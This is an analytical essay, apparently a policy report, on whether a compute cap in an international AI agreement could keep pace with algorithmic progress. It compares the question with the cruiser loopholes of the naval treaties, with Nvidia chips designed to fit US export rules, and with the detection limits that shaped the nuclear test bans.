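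Gundlach and colleagues get a much lower figure, 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. They tested individual methods and extrapolated the gains to larger runs. The extrapolation is the estimate's weakness, because the largest model in their experiments had 29 million parameters. At the scale of 2023, changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the improvement, measured in logarithms. So a developer who switched to Transformers once and then bought more chips every year would seem to be inventing better algorithms the whole time. Gundlach later studied a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. With the data and the model's size fixed, the gain was only about 1.6-fold a year.

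Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is also skeptical of the high figures. Karpathy's nanochat program can train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, whereas OpenAI paid about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data would reduce the number of operations needed for training. Together they account for a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 per year, which is close to Gundlach's contest result.

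These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measures how quickly others can match an existing model, which they can copy from. Gundlach's contest measures how much better people get at training one small model on the same text. Under a cap, developers would be somewhere between these two situations. They could distill older models, but they would have nothing to copy from when trying to surpass them. Threefold a year is a reasonable guess for abilities that no model has yet, and tenfold for matching an existing model.

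The newest data may make even those guesses outdated. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A compute cap would stop larger runs but not better methods, and loss figures alone can't show which of the two caused the faster fall.

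### A cap of 10^24 FLOP after five years

The table assumes that an agreement like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's takes effect with a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, and that everyone obeys it. A capped run is "worth" the amount of compute that would have given the same capability with the methods available on the first day. The lower half shows where negotiators would have to set the cap to keep capability at its first-day level.

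| | Efficiency rises 3× a year | Efficiency rises 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a capped run after 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| After 3 years | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| After 5 years | 2.4 × 10^26 | 10^29 |
| Cap that holds capability still after 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| After 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 |
| After 5 years | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 |

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, negotiators would have to halve the cap about every eight months to hold capability constant. Within five years, the cap would allow only three days of training on 16 H100 chips. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they would have to halve the cap every three and a half months, and after five years a single H100 could reach it in under three hours, a run too small for any inspectorate to find.

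The bottom of the right-hand column shouldn't be taken literally. Nobody has trained a model with 10^29 FLOP, so nobody knows how capable it would be, and tenfold gains may not continue for five years. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, implies more modest gains. With training compute held fixed, Ho and colleagues estimate a rise of about 0.3 a year, so developers under a cap could repeat the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years. Given the range of their estimate, it could take anywhere from two to ten years.

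Even a cap with gaps this large would slow growth a great deal, though it would come nowhere near stopping it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) breaks recent growth into 1.5-fold a year from better hardware, 2.5-fold from more spending and 3-fold from better algorithms, or about 11-fold a year in total. Over five years, that would multiply to roughly 180,000-fold. If a cap stopped the hardware and spending gains, better algorithms alone would still give 243-fold growth over the same period.

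### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker's 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is the best-known early statement of the problem. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments were then adopting would probably fail to reduce risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports thresholds, cites the essay for several of the weaknesses it admits in its own.

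Later models support much of Hooker's argument. Hooker was writing before o3 showed how far a model could improve with almost no change in pretraining loss. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that was close to the frontier at its release, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the institute's estimate. That is less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the one in the 2023 US executive order, so a regulator who relied on either threshold alone would have missed it.

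Hooker's essay is a strong argument against setting a compute threshold and never revising it, but a weaker one against limiting compute at all, because there is evidence that compute still matters. According to Lorica, pretraining loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress, and improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Ho and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that larger training runs had contributed more to progress over the previous decade than better algorithms had.

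### What defenders of a cap reply

Governments can change the compute limit, and most designers of these agreements plan for them to do so. This works well when the limit is a filter that selects models for testing, because a regulator who lowers it too far only has to test a few more models. Lowering a hard cap causes more problems, because each reduction bans harmless models that were legal the year before and adds smaller sites that inspectors have to find. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits on compute to become unworkable at some point if algorithms keep improving, and considers this progress almost impossible to reverse.

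Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore wants research restrictions like those in the institute's draft if governments are to hold AI back for more than a few months. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, a training run at the compute limit could achieve after five years what would take 2.5 times as much compute today, instead of 243 times. But nobody has tried to enforce such restrictions, and they would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

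A cap might also slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. If most past gains appeared only because training runs kept growing, they should mostly stop once the runs stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress and make new methods harder to discover, since a method that works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test. If the rate under a cap were 1.6-fold a year, as in the contest, then after five years a capped run would match one that used about ten times as much compute at the start, and negotiators could probably keep up with that.

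It would be unwise to count on a compute limit to keep limiting capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability stagnates once compute stops growing, but adds that researchers limited to small runs might learn to use them better, as university laboratories already do. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) doubts that scale has inflated the companies' own figures much. He guesses that they compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Better data may not depend on scale in the same way either.

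The last reply is that a fixed stock of chips limits how many copies of a model a country can run at once. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, if AI systems learn to do more of the research but need as much compute as before, the same chips have to cover more tasks and progress can't keep accelerating. This is a reason to limit chips, which a training cap alone doesn't do. A chip limit also becomes less effective as models become more efficient to run. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of that improvement is about 2.5-fold a year, so chips that support 1,000 AI researchers today would support nearly 16,000 in three years. For some dangers the number of copies hardly matters, because a single copy on a few chips could be enough for a cyberattack.

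Tadepalli also asks whether AI research could speed itself up without any new chips. It did in 49% of simulations, though he warns that this is not the probability that it will happen. The simulations leave out any bottleneck from training compute, which a cap would create.

### What measurement would settle this?

Existing estimates are mostly based on past models that different companies trained at different sizes, with different data and often with help from stronger models. Negotiators need a narrower estimate of how much more capable the best possible model at 10^24 FLOP becomes each year.

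A laboratory could measure this directly by taking its best training recipes from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and using each to train models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, counting reinforcement learning and the generation of training data. It would train each model twice, once with a stronger model as a teacher and once without. Testers would then give every model the same hacking exercises and the same amount of compute to attempt them. By the institute's estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the 18 runs would cost about $7 million, plus the cost of adjusting the older recipes to each size.

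Comparing the three sizes would show how much of the gain depends on scale. Comparing the runs with and without a teacher would separate gains that help a developer catch up with existing models from gains that move beyond them. If the newest recipe at 10^24 FLOP beat the older ones by only a factor of 1.5 a year, a cap could last for years with occasional revision. If the factor were close to ten, a cap would last a year or two, and negotiators should plan for what comes after it.

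Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than money, because the recipes are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. Davidson wants the companies to publish their data on algorithmic progress, and Cotra and Denain have asked for more detail behind OpenAI's loss figures. In Tadepalli's model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, more than all the other unknowns combined.

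Outsiders can run a rougher check with public data. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, nearly four times the cap. Scher's critic forecast that within a year somebody would match it with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Scher thought a drop of that size quite likely. If they were right, by this autumn a developer could match a model that the cap would have banned in 2025 while staying well under the cap.

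## What states build when a cap is set on what can be measured

From 1922 to 1936, the world's biggest navies limited the weight of their warships by treaty. Weight was a proxy for fighting power, much as training compute would be for a model's abilities. Naval architects therefore tried to fit as much fighting power as possible into the permitted weight.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922 to stop a race in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battle cruisers. The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, considered these ships the ultimate measure of naval power, according to an account from Kansas State University. They were also very expensive. Britain's economy had shrunk by 9.7% in 1921, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer,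 2023), and British and Japanese leaders both expected to lose a building race against the United States.

### Tons and inches

The negotiators needed numbers that each navy could declare and the others could roughly check. A ship's weight limits how much armor, engine and gun it can carry. The caliber of a gun, the width of its barrel, is a fair guide to its power. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of the caliber, so a 16-inch shell weighs about eight times as much as an 8-inch one. Weight and caliber are both hard to change once a ship is afloat.

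The treaty's text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets these limits:

| | Total tonnage allowed | Largest ship | Largest gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | US and Britain 525,000 each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each | 35,000 tons | 16-inch |
| Aircraft carriers | US and Britain 135,000 each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each | 27,000 tons, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8-inch |
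| Other warships | No limit | 10,000 tons | 8-inch |

With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years.

A ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the parties also had to agree on when to weigh it. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel helped the Americans, whose ships had to cross the Pacific. If fuel had counted, an American ship would have had to give up guns or armor to carry it, while an Italian ship that stayed in the Mediterranean would not. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, notes that no ship was ever in this condition. The American cruiser Pensacola, for example, came to about 9,100 tons by the treaty's definition and about 11,500 fully loaded.

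The treaty had no inspectors. When a country replaced a capital ship or carrier, it had to tell the others when it laid the keel, and report the new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draft. (The beam is a ship's width and the draft is how deep it sits in the water.)

### A race to 10,000 tons

The limits in the bottom row of the table left a gap, because a navy could build as many 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns as it could pay for. The negotiators had chosen those numbers largely to let Britain keep its new Hawkins-class cruisers, which were slightly smaller and had 7.5-inch guns. They meant the numbers as a maximum, but every major navy designed ships to match them.

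A 1925 newspaper article in New Zealand's Papers Past archive predicted a new race, because experts in all the leading powers were putting as much speed and striking power as possible into ships of this size. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) counted roughly seventy of them and called the design "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", though it found little in the experience of the First World War to justify it. Navies wanted these ships because they were the most powerful allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

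Designers then had to fit everything into 10,000 tons, and they usually sacrificed armor. Britain's former director of naval construction wrote that one well-placed salvo of 8-inch shells would put these cruisers out of action, according to Papers Past's *Royal Navy Cruisers*. In the same report, one foreign cruiser needed 61,000 horsepower to reach 30 knots and 110,000 to reach 32.75, which is 80% more power for 9% more speed. The Americans were so careful with weight that Pensacola ended up about 900 tons under the limit, which they could have used for armor.

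Japan went furthest in saving weight. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016), a thesis on American intelligence about Japan, describes the Yūbari, a small cruiser of 1922 built as an experiment to match the speed, range and broadside of an ordinary light cruiser at 57% of the weight. The experiment mostly worked, though the ship was 419 tons too heavy.

Competition also moved into smaller ships. France and Japan used the lack of limits on cruisers and submarines to make up for having fewer battleships, according to Pen & Sword's summary of its book *Warships After London*. Japanese admirals regarded 8-inch cruisers as "semi-capital" ships that could offset their inferior battleship ratio, according to a document collection from Aberystwyth University. Japan's Fubuki-class destroyers, begun in 1926, were the largest and most advanced in the world, and each had nine tubes for 24-inch torpedoes.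 The oxygen-fueled torpedo that Japan put into service in 1935 could travel up to 40 kilometers, and the rules on tonnage and guns did not limit its range. Such improvements got more capability from the same permitted tonnage, much as algorithmic progress gets more capability from the same compute.

All of this was legal, apart from ships that turned out heavier than declared.

### The London repair

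A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers and failed. The British wanted many small ones to protect their trade routes. The Americans had few bases on which to refuel and wanted large ones. Three years later, with the world economy collapsing, the London Naval Treaty divided cruisers into two categories according to their guns:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
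| Heavy cruisers, with guns above 6.1 inches | 18 ships | 15 ships | 12 ships |
| Light cruisers, with guns up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |

The treaty limited heavy and light cruisers, destroyers, and submarines. These limits closed the gap the powers had used for eight years, but didn't remove the ships they had built in that time. The treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand gives the heavy-cruiser numbers, and Naval Gazing (2019) gives the light-cruiser tonnages.

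It produced another new type of ship. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, and the treaty limited the caliber of its guns but not their number. The US Naval Institute article had pointed out that a 6-inch gun fires two to three times as fast as an 8-inch one, and that a ship with nine to twelve 6-inch guns might beat a heavy cruiser at short range. Ships of the American Brooklyn class and Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen, though Japan had a different plan for its ships.

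### The Mogami class

Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers. According to the warship reference site Navypedia, the Japanese naval staff calculated that the country could legally add 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936, and that the best use of this tonnage was four ships of 8,500 tons followed by two of 8,450. This division set the weight of the Mogami class.

Each ship would officially carry fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets. Pyke recounts that the staff secretly required that the navy be able to replace these quickly with 8-inch guns if Japan left the treaties. The staff wanted nearly everything a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser had on a ship 1,500 tons lighter. The architects used welding and an aluminum superstructure to save weight, but their design was already 1,000 tons too heavy on paper.

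During Mogami's trials in 1935, its welds failed, its hull buckled and two of its turrets had trouble turning. That September, a typhoon damaged two ships of the class along with much of the Fourth Fleet. The navy replaced most of the welded joints with riveted ones and added more weight. From 1939, when Japan was no longer bound by any naval treaty, the navy replaced the five triple turrets with five twin turrets carrying 8-inch guns.

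The Mogami class evaded the limits in two ways. Planning for the larger guns did not break the letter of the Washington text, which forbids countries to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches, but does not forbid building a light cruiser that is ready for heavier guns. The ship's weight was a plain violation. Pyke puts the finished Mogami at 11,169 tons, 31% above the declared 8,500. That figure probably includes some fuel, so the true excess was probably a bit smaller, but the ship was still far heavier than Japan had declared.

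Italy's Zara-class heavy cruisers had no convertible parts, but Italy deliberately built them over the 10,000-ton limit. Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* lists one of them at 11,683 tons.

### How anyone found out

A ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. Anyone who knows a hull's length, beam and draft can therefore estimate its weight:

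weight in tons = length × beam × draft × fullness ÷ 35

Fullness is the share of its surrounding box that a hull fills, a little over half for a slim cruiser. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59.75 feet and a draft of 14.75 feet. With a fullness of 0.54, those dimensions come to about 8,570 tons, almost exactly the official figure. But the real draft was about 18 feet, which gives roughly 10,450 tons. Whoever supplied the dimensions had kept them consistent with the declared weight by understating the draft, which is hidden under water.

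Professional judgment was enough to raise suspicion. When British naval intelligence showed Japan's official figure to the Royal Navy's chief designer in 1935, he concluded that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. The British dockyard at Gibraltar could see that Gorizia was well over the limit when the ship came in for repairs after a fuel explosion in August 1936. By then the treaties had four months left to run.

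The Americans took much longer to find out about Mogami. They heard about the disastrous trials and wrongly assumed that the ships were barely seaworthy. In April 1940 their naval attaché in Tokyo correctly reported that the class now had ten 8-inch guns, and that Japan had planned this from the start. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because the design could not carry such heavy turrets. The objection would have been sound if the ships had really weighed 8,500 tons, so the lie about their weight also kept the guns secret. The Americans learned the truth only after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when they photographed the burning wreck of Mikuma, one of Mogami's sisters. Pyke says that those photographs were enough to estimate the displacement. The recognition sheet from that October lists 14,000 tons next to the official 8,500.

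Declarations and spies were much better at revealing that a ship existed than how big it was. Once the limits had lapsed, Japan hid its giant battleships Yamato and Musashi behind fences and curtains and disguised their cost in the budget as spending on fictitious destroyers. Foreign attachés still knew by 1938 that two very large ships were under construction. But as late as December 1944, American intelligence listed Yamato at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns, when it was actually 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns.

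An AI agreement could probably tolerate errors of this kind. If a developer declared a training run of 10^24 FLOP and secretly used 31% more, the scaling law for small models implies that the extra compute would remove only about 2% more of the removable loss. An excess of that size matters more in a cruiser, where 2,000 tons can separate two classes of ship.

### Was the treaty worth having?

The case for the naval treaties starts with the 66 capital ships that the three largest powers agreed to scrap or cancel, by Maurer and Maurer's count. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives the tonnage as 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. The historian Roger Dingman writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that present-day historians generally agree the treaties promoted international harmony and reduced defense spending. Many Japanese who lived through the Pacific war also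 came to think the treaties had served their country well.

Critics say the rivalry only moved to other types of ship. Arms Control Wonk calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction because navies competed in heavy cruisers and submarines instead. The 1931 US Naval Institute article objected that the treaty had forced a new type of ship on navies and would raise their spending "all along the line". Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the US Navy's history of the Second World War, thought the navy would have been better prepared if the United States had never signed such a treaty.

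A rough comparison favors the treaty, since most of the capital ship tonnage that the three powers gave up did not come back as cruisers. They gave up about 1.78 million tons. Seventy treaty cruisers come to about 700,000 tons, or 39% of that, even counting French and Italian ships and cruisers that navies would have built anyway. The savings in money were smaller than the tonnage suggests because some of the scrapped battleships were old.

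A cruiser was also a poor substitute for a battleship, but aircraft carriers proved more useful. The treaty allowed the signatories to turn condemned capital ships into carriers, and the Americans, lacking forward bases and new battleships, thought harder about how to use them. When Japan attacked in December 1941, its carrier aircraft sank or damaged battleships that the treaty had counted. The treaty had limited carriers too, but it centered on battleships, which were becoming less important.

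The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan had given the required two years' notice. Japan had invaded Manchuria and wanted parity with the British and Americans, and governments had begun to see shipbuilding as a way out of the Depression. These pressures mattered more than the loopholes, but closing the cruiser loophole in 1930 made matters worse inside Japan. Cruisers had been the navy's compensation for accepting a 60% ratio in battleships, and now it had to accept about 60% in heavy cruisers too. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces how opposition grew among naval officers and ended in a violent clash over the London treaty. Prime Minister Hamaguchi forced ratification through, and an assailant shot him a few weeks later. The treaty's opponents eventually drove its supporters from positions of influence in the navy. Before closing a loophole, negotiators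 should consider whether the other side signed because of it.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Washington treaty to argue against signing an AI agreement, because a country can leave and build what it likes while its former partners remain constrained. This is only partly fair, because under the treaty's termination clause one country's notice ended the limits for everybody on the same day. The Americans and British then chose to bind themselves again in the second London treaty of 1936, which let them raise the limit on battleships from 35,000 tons to 45,000 if others exceeded it, and they did so in 1938. They did lose time, but an AI agreement could also include two years' notice and an escape clause.

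### Chips built to a number

The closest parallel in AI comes from American export rules. One government wrote them to control what its own companies sell, so they are not a treaty, but they set a numerical cap on a measurable feature of a product, and Nvidia's engineers responded much as the naval architects had.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both of two limits. The first was a calculating-speed score of 4,800, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The department wanted to stop China from linking chips into clusters large enough to train advanced models or simulate weapons.

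Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first limit and exactly reached the second. Within weeks the company offered the A800, which was the same chip with slower links, and in 2023 it did the same with the newer H100:

| Chip | Calculating score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China without a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Ended October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Never, after October 2022 |
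| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Until April 2025 |

The H800 could calculate as fast as an H100 at the number formats used for training, but its links to other chips were slower. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and, according to its technical report, coped with the slower links by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. Attributing that whole loss to the slower links overstates their effect. Even on that assumption, DeepSeek lost about 15% of each chip and could have made up for it by buying 18% more chips.

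The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped link speed and restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also set lower limits for chips with a high score per square millimeter, so that a company couldn't split one powerful processor into several small legal ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the new limits began.

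This time, fitting under the limit did weaken the chip, at least for training. It takes almost seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had, and when a model is generating text, memory speed often matters more than calculating speed. The rule limited calculating speed, which matters most for training, just as reasoning models were making it more valuable to run models at length.

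In April 2025 the government therefore began to require licenses for the H20 too, based on the speed of its memory and links. Nvidia prepared another chip, the RTX 6000D, whose memory reportedly ran at 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a new limit of 1,400. By then, political decisions mattered more than chip design. Washington let H20 sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue, while Beijing discouraged its companies from buying. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to consider licenses case by case for chips with scores below 21,000. The H200 is still the best chip that China can buy under license, and it is at least as good as the H100 that the first rule had kept out. The government had therefore allowed China more performance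 than Nvidia's designers had achieved within the limits.

### What evasion costs

These cases suggest judging a cap by how much of the permitted thing it takes to replace the forbidden thing. For training, an H100 was worth at most about 1.2 H800s, so the first export rule achieved very little until the department rewrote it. An H100 was worth nearly seven H20s for training, so evasion was still possible but took many more chips and much more power and space. For running models, one H20 could sometimes replace one H100, so the same cap was useless against a danger that comes from running many copies. In a gun duel, no reasonable number of treaty cruisers could replace a battleship, because they couldn't carry its guns or armor.

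Designers can therefore defeat a cap while complying with it if they can give up the measured feature and keep the dangerous one. If the two are physically tied together, designers can still evade the cap, but they lose most of what they wanted. Total training compute is harder to design around than link speed, because no arrangement of hardware reduces the number of operations in a given training run. Better training methods can reduce the number needed to reach a given capability, though, and a cap, unlike a complete ban, gives developers a target. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the whole industry would compete to build the best possible model within that limit, with the money it now spends on larger ones.

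The H800 also suggests a weakness in the proposal to allow chips only in small groups with slow outside connections. That limit would be far tighter than the H800's 400 gigabytes per second, but developers would have a strong incentive to invent training methods that tolerate it and to buy more chips to offset any remaining slowdown.

It matters how quickly a limit can be changed. The Commerce Department took twelve months to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, and it didn't need Nvidia's consent. The naval powers took eight years to close theirs, and they needed the consent of the country that was gaining most from it. In both cases, the chips or ships built to fit the loophole stayed in use. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on H800s, more than a year after it became illegal to export the chip to China without a license.

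Whatever metric a limit uses, a state can obey it while preparing to exceed it as soon as it decides to leave the agreement, as Japan did by giving the Mogami replaceable turrets. Japan needed dockyard time and new turrets to turn its light cruisers into heavy ones, and observers had a chance to see the result. But a country that had filled its data centers with permitted work could switch the same chips to a forbidden training run in days, unless the agreement also limited how many chips it could gather in one place.

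## Whether a prohibition should stop where detection stops

The naval powers could see each other's battleships and disagreed only about how much they weighed. Nuclear tests are harder to police, because a bomb that goes off deep underground can look like a small earthquake from abroad, or like nothing at all. Governments therefore had to decide whether to forbid tests that they might not be able to detect. Their three main test-ban treaties answer this differently:

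| Treaty | What it forbids | How that compares with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Stops about where governments thought detection stopped |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | American and Soviet underground tests above 150 kilotons | Stops far above the smallest test that monitors could detect |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Every nuclear explosion | Also covers explosions far too small to detect |

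A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

### Earthquake or bomb?

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out waves that seismographs can record thousands of kilometers away. The fastest are P-waves, which pass through the Earth's interior much as sound passes through air. Seismologists can work out where the waves started by comparing when the P-waves reach different stations.

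Location alone is enough to identify most seismic events as earthquakes. Nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometers down, and an explosion under the seabed would also send sound through the water. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, cite a study that used only depth and distance from land to identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as earthquakes.

For the other 10%, seismologists compare the P-waves with the slower waves that travel along the surface. When the P-waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as large as an explosion's, because in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, while an explosion pushes outward from one small spot.

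Seismologists developed this method in the 1960s, too late for the first negotiations. In 1958 the experts relied on the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion should push the ground upward at every station, while an earthquake should pull it downward at some of them. But background vibration often hides the first movement. Western experts also pointed out that a cheat could reverse its direction on the record by switching a few wires.

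### The big hole

Fear of fallout led governments to discuss a nuclear test ban. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Four years later, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a complete ban. They found tests in the air and the sea fairly easy to detect, because the sound, radio waves or radioactive debris would travel a long way. For underground tests, they had data from only one explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada.

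They still concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, according to Physics Today. The system would have about 170 monitoring posts around the world and would identify 90% of events as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors might have to visit the sites of those events.

The agreement began to fall apart within months. In January 1959 the Americans announced that, based on new tests in Nevada, the proposed network would be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an air force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton bomb. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero. Romney had assumed too many earthquakes, too insensitive a network and too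 weak a signal from a bomb, but in 1959 nobody had the data to prove this.

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then described a way to cheat. If a bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the blast presses on the walls without permanently deforming the rock, so less of its energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 20-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons. The Soviet delegates were furious, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade one. They eventually conceded that the theory was valid, but said nobody had shown it could work in practice.

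Later experiments confirmed the effect but not the factor of 300. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the largest factor on record is 70, in a salt dome, and that a 2012 study by the US National Academies gave only 20 to 40 for rock. Digging the cavity is also hard. In 1962, American researchers planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and hadn't started building the cavity.

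### Three inspections or seven?

In April 1959 President Eisenhower proposed banning only "policeable tests", meaning those in the ocean and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometers. Khrushchev refused because the Americans could continue testing underground and in space. The following year both sides accepted the idea of banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Americans thought this limit was equivalent to about 20 kilotons. It was actually about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the ban would have been much stricter than they realized. But the two sides couldn't agree on inspections or on what to do about smaller tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year.

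The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of unexplained tremors, but the Soviets suspected that the inspectors would be spies. The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, then 8 to 10, and finally 7. Khrushchev offered two or three.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unexplained seismic events a year in the Soviet Union above magnitude 4.75. Suppose there were 12 such earthquakes in a year, and the Soviets hid three tests among them. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test site, seven inspections would have had an 88% chance of catching at least one test. Three inspections would have had a 52% chance, or 77% over two years. A government planning a long series of tests would have faced a serious risk of detection with either number. Since better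 methods later left almost no unexplained earthquakes, three inspections would probably have been plenty for tests of that size.

Even so, it was hard for Kennedy to accept three inspections a year. Critics in Congress already doubted that the monitoring would work, and a complete ban needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In July 1963 the two sides gave up on banning underground tests and took ten days to agree on a treaty banning all others. The treaty has no verification provisions, because each government assumed that it could detect the forbidden tests with its own instruments.

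### A test a week for thirty years

The 1963 treaty worked as a health measure. Fallout fell greatly, according to Richards and Zavales, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. China carried out the last such test in 1980.

The treaty did very little to restrain weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. The superpowers had moved their testing underground, where the treaty still allowed it, much as the navies had switched to building cruisers.

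By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted to in 1963, but a complete ban still took until 1996. Poor detection may have been partly an excuse, because the US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that an extensive underground program continue. Even if Kennedy had secured seven inspections, he might still have lost the Senate vote. But weak seismology gave opponents a respectable argument, and negotiators exempted underground tests because of it. That exemption remained long after the seismology had improved.

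### 150 kilotons or 467?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Such tests were easy to detect, and by the late 1980s networks outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. It was harder to tell a 150-kiloton test from a 200-kiloton one.

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of its P-waves, using a formula based on explosions whose yields they know. Richards and Zavales give one formula for the Nevada test site and another for part of the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

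Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Suppose the Soviets set off exactly 150 kilotons, which the treaty allows. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is

4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.082

An analyst who used the Nevada formula by mistake would then calculate

log Y = (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.669, so Y = about 467 kilotons

The legal test appears to be more than three times the limit. With the wrong formula, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation.

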